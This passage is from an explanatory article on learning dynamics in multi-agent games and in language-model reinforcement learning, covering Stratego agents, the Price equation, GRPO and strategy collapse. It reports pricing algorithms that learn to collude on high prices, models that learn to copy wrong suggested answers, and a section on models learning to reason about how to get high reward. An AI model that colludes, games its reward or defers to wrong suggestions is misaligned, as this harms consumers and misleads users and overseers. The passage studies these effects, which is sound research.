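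| After 4 updates | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| After 5 updates | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.01 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 |

With a fixed uniform reference, the agents would need a temperature of about 0.1 to reach a combined gain of 0.04. Keeping the temperature high avoids the small steps that low temperatures require.

### Stratego

The best-known use of this method is DeepNash, an agent for the board game Stratego. Each player arranges 40 pieces that the opponent cannot identify, so the game involves far more hidden information than poker. Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues (2022) reported in *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information* that the agent learned the game from scratch. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), DeepNash uses Neural Replicator Dynamics to approximate each rest point. The Decoder's *Deepmind's new game AI is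 set to be a game changer* reports that DeepNash won 97% of its matches against other programs and 42 of 50 games against people. It reached third place on the Gravon games platform.

A newer agent, Ataraxos, has surpassed DeepNash. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) matched it against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player of all time. Ataraxos won 15 of 20 games, lost 1 and drew 4, although Niemeijer could adapt to its play and it could not adapt to his. Its reinforcement learning run cost about 1/500 as much as DeepNash's and used 1/30 as many games.

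Ataraxos still relies on regularisation to prevent cycles and chaos, but lowers its strength during training instead of updating a reference policy. Sokota and colleagues say their main innovation is to shrink the policy updates at the same time. The step-size limit for Q-learners in matching pennies suggests why this matters, because when the temperature is low, halving it requires steps about a quarter as large. In the Stratego runs, weakening the regularisation too quickly brought rapid early gains but left the agent with too little randomness to keep learning, and often made it easy to exploit.

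The comparison with DeepNash doesn't isolate the effect of the learning method, because Ataraxos also searches ahead before each move and has a much faster simulator. The search simulates moves from likely arrangements of the hidden pieces and uses them to apply one more regularised update to the current decision.

Strong play in games with hidden information doesn't always need such careful regularisation. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for a real-time strategy game with plain policy gradient and rewards only for winning or losing. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. A running average of the network's weights consistently played better than the latest weights. This resembles zero-sum games in which average policies converge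 while current policies cycle, although averaging a network's weights is not the same as averaging its policies. Beating people doesn't show that an agent is close to equilibrium, because an opponent trained specifically against it might still exploit it.

### Pricing algorithms

Competing firms increasingly let algorithms set their prices, which raises the concern that the algorithms will learn to keep prices high without the firms agreeing to it. Norman studied this with Cross learners in a prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating means setting a high price and defecting means setting a low one. Each firm earns 0.4 if both prices are high and 0.2 if both are low. If only one firm sets a low price, it earns 0.5 and the other earns 0.1.

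Each firm learns to choose among 16 pricing rules rather than individual prices. A rule sets the firm's next price according to what both firms did in the previous round, and its reward is the firm's average profit over a long series of rounds. Norman ran 100 simulations of 50,000 updates each for three step sizes. With a step size of 0.01, almost all the probability went to a "grim trigger" rule, which sets a high price only if both firms set high prices in the previous round. With a step size of 1, the firms often ended up with rules that were not in equilibrium, which is what lock-in with large steps would produce.

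The replicator equation leads to defection in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, so the available actions matter a great deal here. A firm that chooses among rules can choose one that punishes a rival for cutting prices, such as grim trigger. Two grim-trigger firms average about 0.256 each when their first prices are random, because they continue with high prices only if both start high. When a grim-trigger firm faces one that always sets low prices, both end up earning 0.2. Grim trigger therefore gains if these are the only two rules. This only partly explains the result, because the other 14 rules also affect the path. Norman proves that the rest points that learning can reach from a full mixture of rules are equilibria, but leaves open why the firms select a collusive one.

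Norman also tested a tax equal to the expected harm that each firm's pricing rule causes to others. In this example, the tax is the firm's own profit plus the loss to society from high prices. With the tax, most of the probability in the simulations went to always setting low prices, and the chance that both firms used grim trigger fell to 1.2%. The tax requires a platform that can see each firm's pricing rule, which may be unrealistic in many markets.

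More complex learners can behave similarly. Norman cites experiments by Calvano and colleagues in which Q-learners consistently kept prices high and punished price cuts for a limited time. The effect weakened with more firms but remained substantial with three or four. Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza offer another explanation, based on a continuous-time model of learners that estimate action values. The learners' choices become coupled, so they periodically coordinate on actions that earn more than the one-shot equilibrium. This can happen even if the algorithms lack the memory needed to punish a rival.

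### Choosing partners in a prisoner's dilemma

Agents that can leave a bad partner have another reason to cooperate. Russell and colleagues modelled a large population of policy gradient learners that play a prisoner's dilemma for a fixed number of rounds per episode. Mutual cooperation gives each agent a payoff of b. In any round, defecting earns an agent c more than cooperating would. Under the "out-for-tat" rule, a pair stays together only if both cooperate. Otherwise, the learning agent meets a new partner drawn at random.

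Suppose an episode has two rounds. An agent that cooperates in the first round keeps its partner if the partner also cooperated. Such partners are more cooperative than average, so the agent can expect more cooperation in the second round. The increase in the partner's expected probability of cooperating equals Var(x), the variance of the probability of cooperating across the population. Cooperation costs c in each round, so its total advantage is

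b Var(x) − 2c

If every agent has the same policy, the variance is zero and changing partners brings no benefit. The variance of a probability is at most one quarter, so cooperation can have an advantage in a two-round episode only if b is more than 8c. Longer episodes relax this condition. The opposite rule, where a pair stays together only if both defect, has the same effect over two rounds. If pairs always stay together or always separate, learning leads to defection.

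Russell and colleagues compared their equations with simulations of 1,000 learners, averaged over 30 runs. With b = 3 and c = 0.1, cooperation needs a variance above 0.067. In one comparison, the starting population had a variance of only 0.05, yet the out-for-tat rule produced a cluster of cooperators alongside a cluster of defectors. An equation for the average motion alone would predict that cooperation declines at first, so they added a noise term for chance in the agents' actions and choice of partners. This version closely matched the simulated distributions.

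Noise also explains how cooperation can emerge when all agents start with the same policy. With a larger step size, chance spreads the policies out until some agents gain from cooperating. This effect is strongest at large step sizes, where the equations are least accurate.

### Groups of language-model agents

These learners are much simpler than language models, since each has a single adjustable probability. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked language models to write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude. They then simulated evolution among agents using these strategies. Whether aggressive or cooperative strategies did better depended on which language model had written them.

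The strategies came from real models, but the researchers assumed the evolutionary process, in which users replace poorly performing agents with more successful ones. They did not fit it to records of such replacements. A direct test would track the shares and payoffs of several agent types over time. Under the replicator equation, the logarithm of the ratio of two types' shares should change at a rate proportional to the difference between their payoffs.

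*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) lists destabilising dynamics among seven factors that can contribute to failures in groups of AI agents. These dynamics include feedback loops, cycles, chaos and phase transitions (abrupt shifts in the group's behaviour caused by a small change in conditions). The theory of learning in games firmly supports these concerns for simple learners. Finding out how often such dynamics arise among deployed language-model agents requires measurements of those agents.

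### What multi-agent learning research is for

In their 2007 paper *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, Yoav Shoham, Rob Powers and Trond Grenager criticised research on multi-agent learning for lacking clear aims. They proposed five research agendas: computing solutions to games, describing how people or other agents learn, working out which learning rules are in equilibrium with one another, designing learners for cooperative settings, and designing learners for competitive settings. They also warned against relying too heavily on convergence to a Nash equilibrium as the test of a learning algorithm.

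In the same year, Karl Tuyls and Simon Parsons replied that evolutionary game theory was a better framework than classical game theory. As Bloembergen and colleagues summarise the reply, evolutionary models contribute to all five agendas and let researchers study the learning process, not only the equilibrium it might reach.

The reply addresses the warning about Nash equilibria better than the complaint about aims. A path through the space of policies can reveal cycles or slow learning that an equilibrium leaves out, but whether these matter depends on the model's purpose. In a two-player zero-sum game such as Stratego, a Nash equilibrium remains a sensible target because it limits how much any opponent can win. A study of pricing algorithms has to predict which of many equilibria the firms will reach and whether an intervention such as a tax would change the outcome.

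## Selection among behaviours in language-model training

Researchers now apply the same mathematics to the training of a single language model. The population is the set of answers the model might give to a prompt, and an answer's share is its probability. After a model has learned from text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a test or satisfy a grader. Making some answers more probable also makes any habit that goes with them more probable, such as agreeing with the user or using bulleted lists.

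### A trait changes with its covariance with reward

Suppose answer i has probability xᵢ and reward uᵢ, and the probabilities follow the replicator equation, dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(uᵢ − ū), where ū is the average reward. Let sᵢ measure a trait of answer i, for example 1 if it contains a list and 0 if it doesn't. The average level of the trait is T = Σᵢ xᵢsᵢ. Since each answer keeps its own value of sᵢ,

dT/dt = Σᵢ sᵢxᵢ(uᵢ − ū) = Σᵢ xᵢsᵢuᵢ − Tū = Cov(s, u)

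The trait therefore spreads at a rate equal to its covariance with reward. If 40% of answers contain a list, and these pass the test 70% of the time while the others pass 50% of the time, the covariance is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.048. The share of answers with lists starts to rise at that rate even if lists don't help an answer pass, since they may be common in answers that are good for other reasons.

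George Price, who had a part in defining the ESS, published a more general formula in 1970. Let ωᵢ be the new probability of answer i divided by its old one, and let Δsᵢ be any change in the answer's own trait value. The new average is E[ω(s + Δs)], where E is the average over the old probabilities. Because ω averages 1, subtracting the old average E[s] leaves the Price equation:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ωΔs]

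The first term is selection, and the second is transmission, which in biology covers offspring that differ from their parents. The transmission term is zero for any trait of the text itself, because the same text always has the same value for that trait. It can be nonzero when researchers measure a trait inside the network, because the network's response to the same text may change during training.

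The Price equation is an identity, so it holds for any change in the probabilities, whether the cause is reward, chance or a programming error. However, researchers can calculate ω only after the change has happened. They can use the replicator equation to predict the change, because it assumes that reward alone determines how each probability changes.

Suppose a model has three ways of answering arithmetic questions:

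| Way of answering | Pass rate | Starting share |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | 20% | 49% |
| Shortcut | 60% | 50% |
| Full working | 100% | 1% |

At first, the shortcut has a positive covariance with reward, 0.096. The replicator equation predicts that its share will peak at 78% after about 5 units of time, then drop below 10% after about 15 as full working takes over. The starting covariance alone does not predict this reversal. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derive the Price equation for language models and describe it as a method of accounting. They write that forecasting a whole training run would require a "closure", an extra assumption about how the covariances will change.

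### How GRPO changes selection

Many developers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of policy gradient. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation to get the answer's advantage. If passing answers get a reward of 1 and failing answers get 0, and a fraction p of the answers pass, the standard deviation is √(p(1−p)). The advantages of a passing and a failing answer therefore differ by 1/√(p(1−p)).

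| Success rate | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.95 | −0.10 | 10.05 |
| 10% | 3.00 | −0.33 | 3.33 |
| 50% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 0.33 | −3.00 | 3.33 |
| 99% | 0.10 | −9.95 | 10.05 |

With these advantages as payoffs, the replicator equation makes the success rate rise at √(p(1−p)) instead of p(1−p), which is ten times as fast when the success rate is 1%. Real groups are too small for the full effect. At that success rate, 92% of groups of eight contain no successes, so every advantage in them is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Averaged over all groups of eight, the success rate rises about a quarter as fast as the formula predicts.

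The division can even make GRPO strengthen a habit that lowers the model's average reward. Suppose training uses equal numbers of easy and hard prompts, and half of the answers to each show the habit:

| Prompts | Pass rate with the habit | Pass rate without it | Difference | Difference divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 97% | +0.02 | +0.14 |
| Hard | 47.5% | 52.5% | −0.05 | −0.10 |

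The habit lowers the overall pass rate from 74.75% to 73.25%. But after the division, the gain on easy prompts is larger than the loss on hard ones. If the model can't limit the habit to one kind of prompt, training with large groups will on average make the habit more common.

### Traits that spread without a reward of their own

Soubki and colleagues use the term "trait hitchhiking" for the rise or fall of a trait that the reward doesn't target. Their cleanest demonstration replaced the language model with a table of probabilities for 16 possible answers to each of 512 prompts. Every answer had a hidden quality that set its chance of reward, and some answers had a trait with no effect on reward. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait spread if the researchers had made it more common among high-quality answers and declined if they had made it less common among them.

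They next trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on arithmetic questions with four options. The prompt included another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. After 100 updates, they tested whether changing one wrong suggestion to another changed the model's answer.

| Share of training suggestions that were correct | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong suggestion |
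|---|---|
| No suggestions | 0 of 3 |
| 10% | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

The model could have learned the arithmetic, since it reached 99% accuracy when trained without suggestions. The experiment is a weaker case of hitchhiking than the table of probabilities, because copying a suggestion that is right 75% of the time does earn reward. It is closer to the shortcut in the example above, except that here the shortcut sometimes permanently replaced the arithmetic. GRPO may explain why. Once all eight answers in a group copy the suggestion, they are all right or all wrong, so every advantage is zero and the group no longer trains the model to do the sum. This resembles the lock-in of Cross learners.

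In the third experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on school mathematics problems for 20 updates and tracked, as traits, 15 features of its internal activity extracted with a sparse autoencoder. They trained only the layers after the one they measured, which kept the transmission term at zero. Features that correlated positively with reward at the start generally became stronger, and those that correlated negatively generally became weaker. Most of the change happened in the first three to five updates, although the model's accuracy continued to improve after that.

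In both language-model experiments, the changes estimated with the Price equation closely matched the measured changes. For the internal features, the correlation between the two was 0.98. The estimates used each answer's probability after the update as well as before it, which makes the close match less impressive. The match does confirm that a sample of answers is enough to estimate the selection term accurately. The evidence that reward can change untargeted traits comes from the comparisons between training conditions.

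Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty λs from the reward to suppress an unwanted trait. Under the replicator equation, the trait changes at the rate Cov(s, u) − λVar(s), so selection stops when λ = Cov(s, u)/Var(s). In the list example, this value is 0.048/0.24 = 0.2, the difference between the two pass rates. A developer would have to keep re-estimating the penalty as the covariance changed.

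### Forecasts from the starting model

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an attempt to forecast which behaviours would become more common during reinforcement learning. Beam is an open-weight language model with 501 billion parameters. Reflection wanted to base the forecasts on the checkpoint from just before reinforcement learning, after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers.

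Suppose a behaviour appears in a fraction π of answers, and its average reward is g standard deviations above that of the alternatives. Its average advantage is then (1 − π)g, and that of the alternatives is −πg. Reflection assumes that each update changes a behaviour's score in proportion to its frequency times its average advantage. The behaviour gains kπ(1 − π)g and the alternatives lose the same amount, where k is a constant of the training method. The log-odds L = ln(π/(1 − π)) therefore change at the rate

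dL/dt = 2kgπ(1 − π)

Reflection calls this a "replicator-type equation". Under the replicator equation, the log-odds would change at the rate kg, regardless of π. The extra factor here, 2π(1 − π), is the same factor that separates softmax policy gradient from the replicator equation when there are two actions. It makes the starting frequency matter far more. With kg set to 1, a behaviour that starts at 10% reaches 50% after 6.6 units of time, while one that starts at 0.1% takes 506. Under the replicator equation, the times are 2.2 and 6.9.

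The toy model in Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates the same kind of "rich-get-richer" dynamics.

Reflection measured π and g from a few dozen groups of answers before reinforcement learning, and fitted the constant k to a single completed run. It then predicted the reward gains in 318 post-training runs with a companion equation, in which reward rises at k times its standard deviation within groups. The predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for a simpler predictor based on the best of several attempts by the starting model. With the same constant, the behaviour equation predicted whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions. Reflection used such forecasts to design filters and reward changes to reduce unnecessary formatting and answers that rely on templates.

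The 318 runs are good evidence for the reward equation, but they don't test the behaviour equation's extra factor. If "passing the test" counts as a behaviour, the behaviour equation makes the success rate rise at 2p(1 − p) times the speed the reward equation gives, so the two equations disagree most when success is very rare or very common. All the runs came from one company's training system, so the fitted constant may be of little use elsewhere.

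Under both equations, a behaviour that starts at zero stays at zero. Reflection faced this problem when it wanted Beam to decline questions it couldn't answer, because the starting model rarely declined. Its engineers first fine-tuned the model on examples, two thirds of which showed a refusal to answer. In reinforcement learning, the reward was then 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer, so answering had a higher expected reward than declining only if the model was right more than half the time. The engineers also discarded questions for which all 16 trial answers received the same reward, since GRPO would have had no difference in reward to select on.

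Reinforcement learning can amplify a behaviour that starts with a very low probability. *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) reports a case in which general warm-up training raised a model's probability of handling one radar problem correctly from 0 to between 0.2% and 1.1%. Reinforcement learning then amplified the skill, although the model had seen no example of it. In cases where a model had seen examples, learning succeeded in all 22 with a probability of at least 2%. Below 0.5%, the probability didn't predict whether learning would succeed. The researchers noticed this pattern only after the experiment, so the thresholds need a separate test.

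### Shared weights

In the replicator equation, the reward for one answer affects the probabilities of other answers only because all the probabilities must sum to one. A neural network computes these probabilities from shared weights, so every update affects many answers at once, including answers to other prompts.

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, measure this effect with a coupling kernel. Let Uᵢ be the gradient of ln xᵢ with respect to the network's weights, and let Kᵢⱼ = Uᵢ·Uⱼ. A small update of step size α that reinforces answer j with advantage Aⱼ changes ln xᵢ by about αAⱼKᵢⱼ. If Kᵢⱼ is positive, the update makes both answers more probable. Averaging over all the answers the model might sample gives

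d ln xᵢ/dt = Σⱼ xⱼAⱼKᵢⱼ

This becomes the replicator equation, with the advantages as payoffs, if Kᵢⱼ is 1/xᵢ when i = j and zero otherwise. In a real network, the entries for i ≠ j matter too. Huang and colleagues compared correct solutions to the same mathematics problems and found that coupling was much more positive between solutions using the same method than between solutions using different methods, where it was weak or negative.

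Coupling can spread a behaviour to tasks where it lowers the reward. Suppose that asking the user a follow-up question has an advantage of 1 in customer-service tasks and −0.2 in ordinary conversation. If half of the push from customer service carries over to conversation, the net push there is −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3. Reflection reports this kind of leakage. After training on tasks that required follow-up questions, its model began to ask unnecessary ones in other conversations, and the developers had to add penalties to reduce them. The Price equation still holds here because ω includes every effect of the update, whatever its source. A replicator equation for conversation alone would wrongly predict that the behaviour becomes less common there.

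The same mechanism is central to a debate about reward-seeking, where a model habitually reasons about how to get a high reward and acts on that reasoning. A model can also earn high rewards without thinking about reward at all, by learning good habits for each task. *Physics of RL* presents a toy model of the competition between the two. If a model reasons about reward in a fraction q of its answers, its expected reward is

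qa + (1 − q)b

where a is the average reward with such reasoning and b the average without it. Reward-seeking grows while a exceeds b. But a and b also improve with practice, and each improves faster the more often the model answers in that way. Reward-seeking can therefore win if it starts out more effective and the local habits improve slowly, or if it starts out no better and improves fast.

The post proposes that training on more environments, each with its own tasks and grader, makes reward-seeking more likely. Suppose each environment's push towards reward-seeking carries over at a tenth of its strength to every other environment, while local habits don't transfer. With 50 environments, reward-seeking gets 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9 times the push it would get in isolation. In the post's simulations, more environments could offset a lower starting probability of reward-seeking, and the boundary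 between the two outcomes was nearly a straight line on logarithmic axes. The result depends on reward-seeking having an advantage on average and transferring at least as well as local skills. The model also assumes that practice at one way of answering never helps the other, which the post describes as probably unrealistic.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, moves from toy models to measurements of how training selects among behaviours. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for identifying which pressures in training make a trait more or less common, and reports tests on several training pipelines and models. Separating the pressures is useful because a developer who knows which part of training makes a trait spread can change that part instead of only penalising the trait.

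### Collapse to a single strategy

Selection reduces the variety of a model's behaviour, and Huang and colleagues argue that this loss can ruin the model. They trained models from two families, Qwen and Phi, with five GRPO-style methods. Accuracy on a mathematics competition improved at first, then fell abruptly under every method.

The explanation combines two theorems about strategies, defined as groups of answers that respond similarly to updates. The first is that training concentrates nearly all the probability for a given problem on one strategy, if the step size and answer length meet certain conditions. The second is that a model needs a minimum number of usable strategies to maintain its accuracy. Training therefore keeps removing strategies until the model has too few to maintain its accuracy.

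The argument depends mainly on the second theorem, because concentration alone needn't do harm. If rewards are fixed, average reward under the replicator equation rises at a rate equal to the variance of reward, so losing the worse strategies improves performance on the training problems. The evidence for the second theorem is thin. Huang and colleagues found that models with 1.7 billion to 72 billion parameters all satisfied the predicted minimum, but this doesn't show that a model below it would collapse. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes selection differently. In its experiments, reinforcement learning directed different problems to different strategies that the model had seen in its earlier training data. A model could then have one strategy per problem and still keep many strategies overall.

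A common safeguard is to penalise the model for moving away from a reference policy, usually its own policy before reinforcement learning. If the penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference policy, the best policy gives each strategy a probability proportional to its reference probability times e^(R/β), where R is its reward. This is softmax choice with β as the temperature. If two strategies are equally likely under the reference policy and their rewards differ by 0.1, the better one gets 73% of the probability at β = 0.1 and more than 99.99% at β = 0.01. Huang and colleagues prove that no fixed penalty of this kind prevents concentration once the reward gap is large enough relative to β.

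Huang and colleagues' remedy, Mesh Learning, gives the model a different suggested method for each group of answers and adds a term that keeps any one strategy from outgrowing the others. It improved accuracy over the baselines by up to 13.4 percentage points for Qwen and 11.5 for Phi. Another language model supplied the suggestions, so part of the gain may come from that model's help. Huang and colleagues also propose a warning signal that compares the directions in which a group's answers push the network's outputs. It is 1 if the pushes are unrelated and equals the group size if they are identical. In their GRPO runs, the signal passed an alarm threshold of 1.013 well before accuracy fell.

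### What carries over from groups of agents

Much of the theory of learning in games assumes that each learner's opponents also learn. A single model trained on fixed tasks has no such opponents, and each of its answers has a fixed expected reward. Under the replicator equation, its average reward therefore never falls, which rules out the cycles seen in matching pennies and the chaos seen in rock-paper-scissors when ties have a nonzero payoff. On a single prompt, dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards changes only the speed of learning. When the model uses the same weights for many prompts, this division can make average reward fall, as it did with the habit that helped on easy prompts and hurt on hard ones.

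The results about individual learners carry over better. Rare behaviours can vanish by chance when groups are small, and the strength of exploration or of a reference penalty affects where learning settles. Large steps can also make a model overshoot, as they do in the congestion game.

Learning becomes a game again when the reward for an answer depends on how often the model gives it. Reflection, for example, recalibrates its grader with new human ratings of the trained model's answers, so the grader changes as the model does. Self-consistency training is a simpler case, which rewards a model when its answers agree with each other. If there are two possible answers and the reward is 1 for matching a second sample, an answer's expected reward equals its probability. This is the coordination game with one population instead of two. Below a temperature of 0.5, an even mix of the two answers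 is unstable, and the model settles on one of them whether or not it is correct.

*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) tests such boundaries in practice. It gives an upper boundary for exploration, above which a model should not end up committed to one answer, and a separate lower boundary. The researchers started some runs from a broad spread of answers and others from an already collapsed model, a comparison that can reveal hysteresis. In repeat experiments with new random seeds, including 72 runs with a language model, no run violated either boundary.
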